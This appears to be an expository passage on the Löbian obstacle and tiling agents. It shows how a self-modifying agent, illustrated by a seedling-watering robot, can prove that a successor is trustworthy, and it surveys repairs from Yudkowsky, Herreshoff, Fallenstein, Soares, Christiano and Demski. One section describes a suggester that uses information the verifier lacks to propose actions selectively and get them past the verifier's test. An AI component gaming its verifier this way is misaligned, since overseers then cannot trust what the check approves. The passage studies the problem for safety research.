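The derivation also needs no arithmetic beyond what is used to construct L. If □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A", many standard logics of knowledge and belief contain all three conditions. Logics of knowledge such as S4 and S5 also contain □P → P, because only truths can be known. KD45, a common logic of belief, contains only the weaker assumption that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but this is still □P → P for the case where P is a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that all of these logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L, and proposes two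 replacements that stay consistent. The usual versions are consistent as long as no agent in the model can construct such a sentence about its own beliefs, but an agent that reads its own source code can.

### Where the parent's proof breaks

When T and T′ are the same theory, Löb's theorem applies to the whole family of sentences "this action is at least as good as the fallback after this reading", because line 4 covers every reading and every action. If T proved line 4, it would also prove every sentence in the family. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, T would prove that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

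In the seedling case this is false. After a wet reading, the fallback is to wait, which is worth 0.92, while watering is worth 0.45. T can derive these values, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved line 4.

If T is ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, line 4 is unavailable and the proof stops at line 3. The robot goes back to waiting, leaving the better program unused in memory, and most of its seedlings die. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, would also stop the robot from switching to an exact copy of its present suggester and verifier.

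This is not evidence that the successor is unsafe. If its designers believe that ZFC is sound, they can approve the successor by the argument above. They can hold that belief because they are reasoning outside ZFC, but an agent confined to ZFC cannot derive it. Adding the belief as an axiom changes the agent's theory, and the agent then has no proof that the new theory is sound.

### The same obstacle in the Gödel machine

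Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof, so *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate". Suppose a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself into another that checks proofs in the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the existing verifier cannot prove that theory consistent, because it is the verifier's own theory. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but it would then lose some reasoning power with every rewrite.

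The Gödel machine also needs an upper bound on what its unmodified self might achieve, but cannot prove one. If its theory were inconsistent, its unmodified self could find a proof in favour of any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing without it.

Schmidhuber's weaker version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, helps only a little. If two programs provably take the same actions at the same times, the machine can prove that they have the same expected utility without assuming soundness. It could therefore approve a change that doesn't affect its actions or their timing, but it would still need the upper bound to approve a real improvement.

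### The procrastination paradox

Simply giving the agent more trust in itself can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again with the same source code.

The agent reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, and so it never presses the button.

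The six-line proof justifies this behaviour if we let T assert its own soundness. The fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. If the next version used its fallback, it would also press the button and get 1, so line 2 holds. Line 3 comes from the code, and line 4 is now an axiom. It follows, in line 6, that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing the button, so the verifier accepts doing nothing every time.

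The agent's informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and doesn't use a contradiction. It is therefore fair to blame that trust, even though a theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent and could justify anything. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the argument have exposed problems in two separate attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

With ZFC as its theory, the agent cannot prove line 4, so it falls back on pressing the button. The same weakness leaves the seedlings unwatered. A good repair therefore has to add enough trust for the seedlings to be watered, but not so much that the agent no longer presses the button.

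### Seven rewrites

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₇ has line 4 as an axiom for any successor that reasons in T₆, so it can complete the proof.

The theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. But the successor, which uses T₆, can approve only a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, or one week for a robot that updates itself every night, the agent is down to T₀ and cannot use the argument again.

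Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Logicians can continue the series past all the finite levels, using infinite numbers called ordinals. An agent at the first infinite level could choose a successor at any finite level, such as one million or one trillion, so it would not have to fix the number of rewrites in advance. It would still run out of levels, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

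### An endless series with a false belief

Another repair numbers the theories upwards, so that the series has no last member. T₀ is to prove the soundness of T₁, T₁ the soundness of T₂, and so on for ever. If each theory simply asserted this, they would all be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid the contradiction by attaching a condition to each assertion. Theory Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic with these extra axioms:

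if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true

The condition ψ must be provable in arithmetic for each particular number but not for all numbers at once. For example, ψ(n) could be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". A program can check this for any given n by decoding it. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each Tₙ can confirm its own condition and prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Proving ψ for all numbers would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent, which ordinary arithmetic cannot do.

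An agent that moves from T₀ to T₁ to T₂ can rewrite itself without limit. But Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound, although they are consistent. Another Löbian argument shows that they all prove a false sentence F, "ψ fails for some number". Each theory can prove that if every theory in the series proves F, then F is true. Either ψ fails for some number, which is what F states, or ψ holds for every number, in which case the next theory is sound and F, which it proves, is true. By Löb's theorem, every theory in the series therefore proves F.

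In the example above, the agent believes that ZFC is inconsistent. For any given number, it can also prove that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction. No single check can show the agent to be wrong, because the number it believes in could always be larger than the one checked.

The same kind of false belief keeps the button unpressed. Suppose the agent at step n uses Tₙ and leaves the button alone whenever it can prove that the button will be pressed later. It knows that its successor will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it will be pressed later, and it can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. It therefore leaves the button alone, as does every agent after it, so the button is never pressed even though each agent has proved that it will be.

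### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein suggested a different way to keep the same theory from one version to the next. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the language, which stands for some natural number, without specifying which. The theory Tκ then has the following axioms about itself:

if κ > 0, then whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1

The agent's goal also has to mention κ, for example "the world stays safe for at least κ steps". Suppose κ is 5. The successor will act only if it can prove in Tκ that the world will be safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the parent can conclude that the world will be safe for four steps after the successor takes over. The parent has already checked the present step, so the total is five. The same reasoning works for any positive κ, and if κ is 0 there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the successor without knowing what κ is, and the successor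 can approve another in the same way.

Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axioms are weaker than □P → P. They only have an effect if κ is positive, which Tκ cannot prove. If κ is 0, they imply nothing about the theory's own soundness.

This also has drawbacks. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant explains that such agents think they might become inconsistent after step κ but do not mind, because their goal does not cover anything that happens later. Designers who accept that the theorems of Tκ hold for any value of κ can substitute a million or a trillion and conclude that the world will be safe for that many steps, but the agent cannot draw this conclusion itself. The goal also has an odd deadline, since nothing in the world determines it, and a designer who wanted something to happen eventually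 would have to rephrase the goal.

### Trust in a restricted class of statements

In the same 2013 note, Fallenstein constructs an endless series of theories that are sound. The work was joint with Paul Christiano. The condition ψ is the one about contradictions in ZFC, but the assertion attached to it is weaker. Theory Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic with one extra axiom:

if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

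A consistent theory can prove falsehoods, but if it contains ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove a false Π₁ statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every number ℓ, such and such holds", where a computer could check each case. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved a false one. Some particular ℓ would be a counterexample, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove that by calculation, because it contains ordinary arithmetic. It would then have proved both the general statement and an exception to it, which a consistent theory cannot do. So each Tₙ can prove line 4 for its successor, as long as line 4 only has to cover Π₁ statements.

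The proof that the theories are consistent uses ZFC. If ZFC were inconsistent, ψ would fail at some number and the chain of assertions would stop there, so T₀ would amount to arithmetic plus a finite number of nested consistency claims that ZFC can prove. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent should therefore believe that T₀ is too, and the same follows for the later theories.

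The successors get weaker, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. But they don't lose much strength. Logicians measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal, and since a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

The repair is useful for a goal such as "Do not destroy the world" if the world is computable, because the goal means that the world still exists at every time ℓ, and a computer could in principle check each case. It does not cover "Press the button at some time", which asserts that a suitable time exists and which no finite calculation could refute. The agent therefore has no basis for trusting a successor's proof that the button will be pressed later, so the argument for putting it off fails. The argument that led to the false belief about ZFC fails for the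 same reason, because "ψ fails for some number" also asserts that something exists.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the repair to agents that maximise a weighted sum of utilities over time, as in Orseau and Ring's model. They show how to write a comparison between two such infinite sums as a Π₁ statement. We get an upper bound on the new plan's value by adding up its first few steps and assuming the maximum utility of 1 for all the rest, and a lower bound on the fallback's value by doing the same with 0 in place of 1. The new plan is at least as good as the fallback if and only if the upper bound is at least as high as the lower bound, however many steps we add up on each side.

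For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose the fallback keeps 0.6 of the seedlings alive at every step, and someone claims that a plan that keeps 0.5 alive is at least as good. After one step, the optimistic figure for the plan is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is too high to refute the claim. After three steps it is 0.5625. The pessimistic figure for the fallback after five steps is about 0.581, which is higher, so the claim is false. Any false claim of this kind can be refuted after finitely many steps, so a consistent theory cannot prove one. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore trust the comparisons that its successor proves in Tₙ₊₁, if a computer can calculate the utilities and weights exactly.

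Discounting also changes the button problem. If the agent receives 1 at every step from the time it presses the button and 0 before that, examining slightly more than the first step of each plan is enough to show that never pressing is worse than pressing now. With these weights, the most that the never-pressing plan could earn falls to 0.25 after two steps, while pressing now has already earned 0.5.

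All of this repairs only line 4. The agent still has to prove lines 1 and 2, which concern its environment, and that may be difficult in a complicated world. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that it is possible in causal graphs (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects) with a specific structure. He restates the earlier proof using these graphs and finds simpler conditions under which an agent can build a successor like itself.

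### Four conditions for a satisfactory repair

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a repair to meet four conditions. An agent should be able to approve successors of its own kind indefinitely. Its general beliefs should agree with its particular ones, so that it doesn't believe an exception exists while denying every possible instance. It should be able to trust the program it is already running. It should also trust an outside prover, such as a computer it finds in its environment, as much as it trusts its own proofs.

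| Repair | Indefinite rewriting | Coherent general beliefs | Trust in its own program | Equal trust in an outside prover with the same theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker and weaker theories, from T₇ to T₀ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Endless series with a condition | Yes | No | No | No |
| κ steps | Yes | Yes | Only for κ − 1 | No, the outside proof counts only for κ − 1 |
| Endless sound series, Π₁ statements only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

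Two of the repairs meet the first two conditions together, which is progress over an agent that cannot approve even a copy of itself. The other two conditions are harder to meet because they involve the same theory on both sides. An agent in the endless sound series can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent but cannot prove this of Tₙ, the theory it is using, so it has better grounds for trusting its successor than for trusting itself.

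The robot's inability to trust outside provers may matter less in practice than it seems. Suppose the robot finds a computer that also reasons in ZFC and displays "there is a proof that watering is safe". The robot cannot infer from this that watering is safe. But if it gets the full proof, it can check every line and reach the conclusion by its own reasoning. The problem remains for proofs that are too long to copy or check, and for proofs that nobody has found yet, such as a successor's future proofs.

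*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* mentions another possible solution, which is to limit what a machine may rewrite in its own source code. If the machine may not rewrite its proof checker, it never has to approve a new one. But this conflicts with the reason Fallenstein and Soares gave for treating all actions alike. A machine that may not edit its checker could still build a second machine without one, unless the restriction covers that too.

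### A machine-checked version

A proof about an agent's trust in proofs can easily contain a subtle mistake, and a working agent would need the proof in a form that a computer can process. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) put part of it into such a form using HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic (HOL). They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ".

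To do this, they constructed a model of HOL within HOL, so that sentences of the inner logic can be treated as mathematical objects. Because HOL is sound, any sentence provable in the inner logic is true in the model. They also had to show that φ means the same in the model as it does outside, since otherwise we could not infer φ from its truth in the model.

Löb's theorem still applies to HOL4, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume in the outer logic that a large cardinal exists. This makes the outer logic stronger than the inner logic, which lacks the assumption. Their result is like a single step down from T₁ to T₀. They extend it with an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to implement model polymorphism, in which the inner model can vary with a numerical parameter.

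MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the institute where Fallenstein worked, explains the reason for the project. Fallenstein was concerned that people who study only the mathematical theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The two did run into difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, the most important of which came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. So far they had only the step of trust, without an agent that used it to choose a successor, and their next goal was to build toy agents within HOL.

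### Requiring proofs without requiring self-trust

Recent work has mostly avoided the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues, for example, replace proof with expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead of exact self-verification.

A self-modifying system can still use proofs if it does not have to prove that its own logic is sound. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs that can inspect and change themselves be required to supply a proof with each change. She argues that advances in verification and large language models make this idea worth revisiting, and that it would let us prove properties of a system whose code changes while it runs.

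For the seedling robot, such a property might be that the pump never runs for more than ten minutes an hour. A language model could write a new control program together with a proof that the program respects the limit, and a small checker could accept or reject the proof. If the checker never changes, the robot does not have to prove that the checker's theory is sound, so Löb's theorem does not block the arrangement. The robot's owner still has to believe the theory is sound, as mathematicians believe of the theories they use. The proof does not show that the new program is better for the seedlings, and people have to approve any change to the checker.

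## Letting a successor act on observations and probabilities

Before the new program takes any readings, a checker can confirm that it will pump for no more than ten minutes an hour, because that limit doesn't depend on the soil. Whether the program will help the seedlings does depend on those readings, so the parent has to decide tonight whether to trust what its successor will do tomorrow with information that neither of them has yet.

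### Premises the parent did not have

The example with the two registers shows how this breaks the earlier proof. Suppose the first register already holds either 2 or 6. The parent cannot tell which, but the successor will have a sensor that reads it. The successor should read the number and write the other one in the second register.

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic model, the successor takes an action only if the theory T proves that the action reaches the goal. T does not prove that writing 2 reaches the goal, because T does not rule out that the first register also holds 2. The successor can prove it only after adding the premise "the first register holds 6" from its sensor.

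The parent's argument relied on the step from "T proves that this action reaches the goal" to "this action reaches the goal". A parent that avoids the Löbian obstacle may take that step, but the step does not cover this successor, which acts on what T proves when a premise is added. The parent cannot add the premise to its own theory without knowing what the sensor will show. It also cannot trust T plus every possible premise, since some premises are false.

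Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two answers in 2013. One makes the sensor reading part of the test for action. For example, the successor may write 2 if its sensor reads 6 and T proves "if the sensor reads 6, then writing 2 reaches the goal". This conditional is a theorem of T alone, so the parent, which trusts T, can trust it too. The parent can then reason about all readings at once. Whatever the sensor shows, the successor acts only if T proves the conditional for that reading. Both the conditional and its if-part are then true, so the successor reaches the goal.

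The observation *o* in Fallenstein and Soares's EU(*o*, *a*) serves the same purpose. This answer works as long as the parent can describe in advance the form of everything the successor might learn. Hourly readings from a known sensor meet this condition, although after a year the if-part of each conditional may need 8,760 readings. A rule of thumb that the successor picks up from experience, such as "the left-hand tray dries out faster", meets it only if T can derive the rule from the readings.

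The other answer allows the successor to add sentences to its beliefs, and asks the parent to prove that whatever the successor believes is true of the world. Set theory is strong enough to state this. It can describe the world as a mathematical structure and define what it means for a sentence of the successor's language to be true in that structure. The parent then has to prove three things:

1. The successor's initial axioms are true of the world.
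2. Each sentence that it adds after an observation is true of the world, because the sensor works.
3. Its rules of inference lead only from true sentences to true sentences.

So all the successor's beliefs are true, however long its chains of reasoning get. The parent does not need to know which sentences the successor will add.

This is more flexible, but it requires stronger assumptions. A successor that will approve its own successor by the same method must also reason in set theory, so its beliefs include theorems of set theory. Its parent has to prove those true as well, and by Gödel's second theorem it needs a stronger set theory to do so. If the last robot in a line reasons in ZFC, its parent could use ZFC plus the assumption that one strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, its grandparent could assume two, and so on. Each further parent needs another assumption, much as each rewrite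 needed a weaker theory in the sequence from T₇ to T₀, which allowed only seven rewrites.

Both answers also treat the sensor's readings as certain. If one dry reading in ten is wrong, a parent cannot prove that every sentence added after a dry reading is true.

### New facts can undo a probability

The obvious remedy is to give the successor probabilities, but this removes a property of logic that the parent has relied on. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding an axiom never removes a theorem. If the parent has proved that writing 2 and 6 reaches the goal, nothing the successor learns can undermine that proof unless they started from a false axiom.

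Probability is non-monotonic. After a dry reading, the seedling robot gives dry soil a probability of 0.9, and watering is worth 0.85 against 0.28 for waiting. Now suppose its camera shows a puddle in the tray. Puddles appear 5% of the time when the soil is dry and 90% of the time when it is wet. The probability of dry soil falls to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3.

Watering is now worth 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.57, and waiting is worth 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 1, or about 0.73, so the additional fact has reversed the decision.

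The theorem that dry soil has a probability of 0.9 given only a dry reading still holds, but this is no longer the probability to act on. A proof about expected utility therefore requires checking whether anyone involved in the decision knows something that the calculation leaves out, which a proof about outcomes did not require.

### A coin that the suggester has seen

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's coin example, an action pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The agent takes an action only if it expects to gain more than $20. With a fair coin, the expected payoff is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30, so the action meets this condition. The 2013 draft mistakenly gives the figure as $25, but the error does not affect the argument.

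Suppose the suggester has seen the coin and proposes this action only when it shows tails. The verifier has not seen the coin, so it correctly calculates an expected payoff of $30 from the information it has, and accepts. Every action the agent takes has passed the test, but the agent gets only $10 each time, half of what it requires.

The verifier ought to ask what the action is worth *given that the suggester has proposed it*. If the suggester proposes the action with probability h after heads and t after tails, a proposal is worth

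(50h + 10t) / (h + t)

dollars on average. This is more than 20 only if t is less than 3h. An agent that knew h and t could apply this corrected test, but it would then have to know how its cleverest and least trusted component responds to things that the verifier cannot see.

We can patch the test by assuming that a proposal carries no bad news, for example because h and t are equal, so the expectation is $30 with or without the proposal. But we want an intelligent suggester because it notices things and proposes actions accordingly, so its proposals will usually carry some news. Another patch is to assume that the verifier sees everything the suggester sees, which is hard to arrange if the suggester is a large neural network and the verifier a small proof checker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call their own extension to probabilistic environments very crude, and they leave open what basic criterion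 a self-modifying agent should use once it reasons with probabilities.

Fallenstein and Soares's guarantee for their suggester and verifier holds only if the suggester knows nothing about the world beyond the observation *o* that appears in EU(*o*, *a*). If the robot's suggester has a camera but *o* contains only the moisture reading, a malicious suggester could propose watering exactly when it sees a puddle. Adding the picture to *o* fixes this, but someone must then define expected utility for every possible picture.

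Extra knowledge does no harm when the part that applies the test has it. A successor that looks at the coin and then applies the $20 test itself will take the action on heads, getting $50, and decline it on tails. The parent would like to approve such a successor because it will know more, but to do that, the parent needs beliefs about how good the successor's future probabilities will be.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

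Self-reference causes trouble for probabilities too, because an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not settle on one for some sentences. One example is a sentence that amounts to "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent gives it 30% or more, the sentence is false, so the agent should give it 0. If the agent gives it less than 30%, the sentence is true, so the agent should give it 100%.

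Christiano and colleagues found a way out in 2013 by letting an agent know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent can now assign the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but uncertain which side of 30% it is on. It gives a 30% chance that the probability is very slightly below 30%, which is what the sentence asserts.

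Because of this small amount of ignorance, Löb's theorem does not carry over to the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent gives "watering seedlings with bleach does them no harm" a probability of 1%. By the reflection principle, it is certain that this probability is below 99%. So it is also certain that "if I am at least 99% sure that bleach is harmless, then bleach is harmless", because it is certain that the if-part is false. Yet it still gives bleach being harmless a probability of only 1%. A consistent theory T that contains arithmetic cannot do the same with proofs, since it would have to prove that some sentence has no proof in T, which amounts to proving its own consistency. A comment on Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* points out that any probability assignment of the kind Christiano and colleagues describe must violate a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

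That does not yet give us an agent, because Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment exists but give no way to calculate it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post that presented the result, says the Löbian obstacle remains until somebody has a computable version and works out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The system is also still subject to the procrastination paradox, as Fallenstein and Soares note. The agent at the button can be nearly certain that its successor will either press the button or be nearly certain that a later successor will. Waiting then looks almost as good as pressing to that agent and to every later one. The imprecision in the agent's self-knowledge does not prevent this, because it can be arbitrarily small at each step and there is no last step at which an agent has to press. With probabilities,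 the theorem that kept the agent from trusting its successor no longer applies, but probabilities alone do not set a safe limit on that trust.

### When an agent has no wish to change itself

Demski and colleagues start from expected utility and treat an agent at each moment of decision as a separate party. One party trusts another if, given the chance to modify it in any of a particular set of ways, it does not prefer to do so. An agent's design tiles if earlier versions trust later ones.

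In their model, a policy is a list that pairs every possible observation with an action, and an agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Some actions also overwrite entries in the list. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the list unchanged. For example, if a robot can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. In any policy that contains overwriting actions, we can replace each one with its counterpart and write the changes it would have made directly into the list. The new policy behaves the same way without any self-modification.

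The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. They choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they observed anything. In the standard illustration, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the flip, however, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays without needing a rewrite. An agent that decides afresh after each observation would want to rewrite its later self to pay, so its design does not tile.

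A decision rule that uses the agent's original probabilities usually gives the same answers as learning from observations would, because the agent chooses a separate response to each observation. The seedling robot's response to a dry reading doesn't affect what happens after a wet one, so it still waters when dry and waits when wet. The two approaches give different answers only when a response to one observation affects what happens under others.

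Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias that the agent sees flipped several times before the game. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the sequences of flips the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which sequence it saw.

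The easiest tiling theorem concerns an agent that picks its whole policy at once. If the world responds only to what the agent does and not to how it is built, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because any policy with rewrites behaves like some policy without them. But no agent could list in advance its responses to all 2^10,000 possible pictures from the robot's camera. An agent that had already worked out all its later decisions would also have no need to trust a later self to make them.

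UDT 1.0, the earlier version of UDT, is more realistic because the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice before the second but telling it which round it is in. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability q, pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and pressing red is worth 5q dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice would pay double, so an agent with this weakness has a reason to rewrite itself.

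Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that each part of a good policy also looks good on its own, which lets them prove a tiling theorem in a few lines. They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only on the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. In their main theorem, the agent reasons about how it makes decisions.

### The main theorem, applied to the robot

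Suppose that this evening the robot can install a lock that will force it to water tomorrow if the sensor reads "dry". The argument against the lock goes as follows:

1. Installing the lock is worth as much as pretending to install it, given that the robot will water tomorrow after a dry reading.
2. This is at most the value of the best combination of an action this evening and a response tomorrow.
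3. The best combination is worth no more than the best action this evening, given that tomorrow's robot will choose its own part of the best combination.
4. Tomorrow's part of the best combination is also the response that looks best when the robot considers it on its own.
5. The robot already knows that tomorrow it will choose whatever looks best, so this condition adds nothing to its present expectations.

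The lock is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the code alone. The robot only needs to know that it will choose by the same rule, not whether it will water tomorrow. This is the kind of general reasoning that Vingean reflection calls for, and it does not involve Löb's theorem.

The conclusion is too narrow to let the robot approve a new program with a better pump routine, which is what it needed from the earlier proof. In this model, a rewrite can only dictate the robot's responses, and cannot make it faster or improve its estimates. The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to abandon its way of deciding, but not that it would recognise a better successor. The agent might also still rewrite itself when the rewrite and the alternative are exactly equal in value.

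Each step needs an assumption, and some of these suit a learning robot better than others.

| Assumption | What it requires | Plausibility for a robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness (line 1) | A rewrite is worth the same as its harmless double plus the response it would have forced | Good if rewriting is cheap and reliable. It fails if installing the lock drains the battery or may break the controller |
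| Limited Self-Modification (line 1) | A rewrite changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further rewrites | Poor. A new control program, or an update to a neural network, changes many responses at once |
| Faith in Joint Argmax (line 3) | The robot values "whatever my later self finds best" at least as highly as the best combination it could name | Poor at first, when its estimates are rough, and better with experience |
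| Action Coordination (line 4) | The robot is certain that tomorrow's best response is the same whether it considers it alone or together with the best action tonight | Mixed. It can fail if the tank holds enough water for only one watering |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure (line 5) | The robot is certain that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility | Good for a fixed program, but it fails if the robot sometimes experiments |

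Demski and colleagues call it a severe restriction to allow only one changed response, and they expect that others can loosen it considerably. They also expect some restriction to remain in any realistic theorem about learning agents. An agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because the consequences go on forever and it has seen only finitely many of them. If the robot permanently disables its response to wet readings, good results in the first month do not show whether the change was wise.

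They have a sharper doubt about Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the robot to either know exactly or overestimate the value of the response it will choose, even though the robot need not know which response that will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Making such an assumption nearly gives up the aim of trusting a later self whose decisions one cannot foresee.

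The proof also contains expectations about the agent's own expectations, so it runs into the problem of the 30% sentence. Demski and colleagues suggest reworking it within Christiano and colleagues' system, but say the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because no computer can run that system. They put more hope in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove them. So far they have only conjectures about a tiling theorem based on logical induction.

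### Experiments get in the way

A learner often has to try actions that it does not think best. Suppose that after a dry reading the robot waters 95% of the time and waits 5% of the time to see what happens. Its response is worth 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.28, or about 0.82. The lock, which makes it water every time, is worth 0.85. This evening's robot therefore gains by installing the lock, which stops tomorrow's robot from learning about waiting.

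*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, another attempt to prove that a probabilistic agent will trust its later self, runs into the same difficulty. Its argument works only if the later agent always picks the best option, so it fails if the agent sometimes explores, choosing another option in order to learn. But the argument also requires a well-defined expected utility for every action. To calculate the expected utility given an action, we divide by the probability of that action, which is zero if the agent is certain never to take it. Exploration is the usual way to keep these probabilities above zero.

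A robot that counted the value of what it learns might decide against the lock. If a month of experiments lowered its results by 0.03 during that month but raised them by 0.05 for the rest of the year, the gain would far outweigh the loss. The utility in the calculation would then have to cover the whole year instead of one day. The robot would also have to estimate in advance how much it stands to learn.

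### How much an error matters

The theorem requires exact equalities and a robot that never underestimates itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines how badly things go when the robot is slightly wrong. The note has no date or byline, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. Its author is probably Ed, who hosts it on his personal website. He gives no surname and describes himself as a researcher in alignment and quantitative finance and a doctoral student in mathematics.

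Suppose the robot values the best combination at 0.85 but underestimates its later self, and expects only 0.82 from leaving the choice open. Line 3 is then wrong by 0.03. The proof uses this assumption once, and no other line multiplies the error, so the lock can look better than leaving the code alone by at most 0.03. If the battery power and time needed to install the lock are worth more than that, the robot still has no reason to install it.

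Errors in lines 4 and 5 add up in the same way. If the robot's doubts about them add 0.01 and 0.005, the lock may look better by a total of 0.045. The bound has to cover every rewrite available to the robot, so it must allow for the largest error.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* then argues that learning makes the errors disappear on average. Its agent repeatedly chooses among a finite number of combinations of actions, receives rewards, and compares them with what its hypotheses predicted. The argument requires each combination's average payoff to stay constant over time. This is reasonable for seedlings under a lamp, but less reasonable for seedlings on a windowsill from January to June, because the light changes with the seasons.

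The result also needs either an assumption that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent, a weaker guarantee that covers only some policies, or a commitment to explore. An agent that commits to exploring keeps trying every combination forever, but less and less often, so its average loss from experimenting approaches zero. It can learn what an irreversible rewrite is worth without carrying it out. Under the fairness assumption, the robot can judge the lock by pretending to install it and then watering after a dry reading.

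These long-run claims depend on many more conditions than the additive bound does, and they need independent checking before anyone relies on them. Even if they are correct, a robot that keeps trying every combination forever will sometimes water plants with bleach, if bleach is among its options. The owner can replant a tray, but the robot can't learn anything after an action that destroys its controller.

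A low average error can also hide rare errors that never stop. Suppose the robot misjudges its later self by 0.03 on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds it has made seven such errors, and its average error is about 0.0000002. On any of those rounds a permanent rewrite may look worthwhile, and if the robot makes it on round 1,000, good judgement on later rounds can't undo it.

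## Learning a model of a world that contains the learner

A robot needs a model of the world that includes itself to predict what permanently rewriting itself would do. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, learns in a way that leaves it out of its own model.

### How AIXI weighs possible worlds

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) traces AIXI's method of prediction to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. The predictor considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. An n-bit program starts with a weight of 1/2^n, so simpler explanations start with more weight. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that observation.

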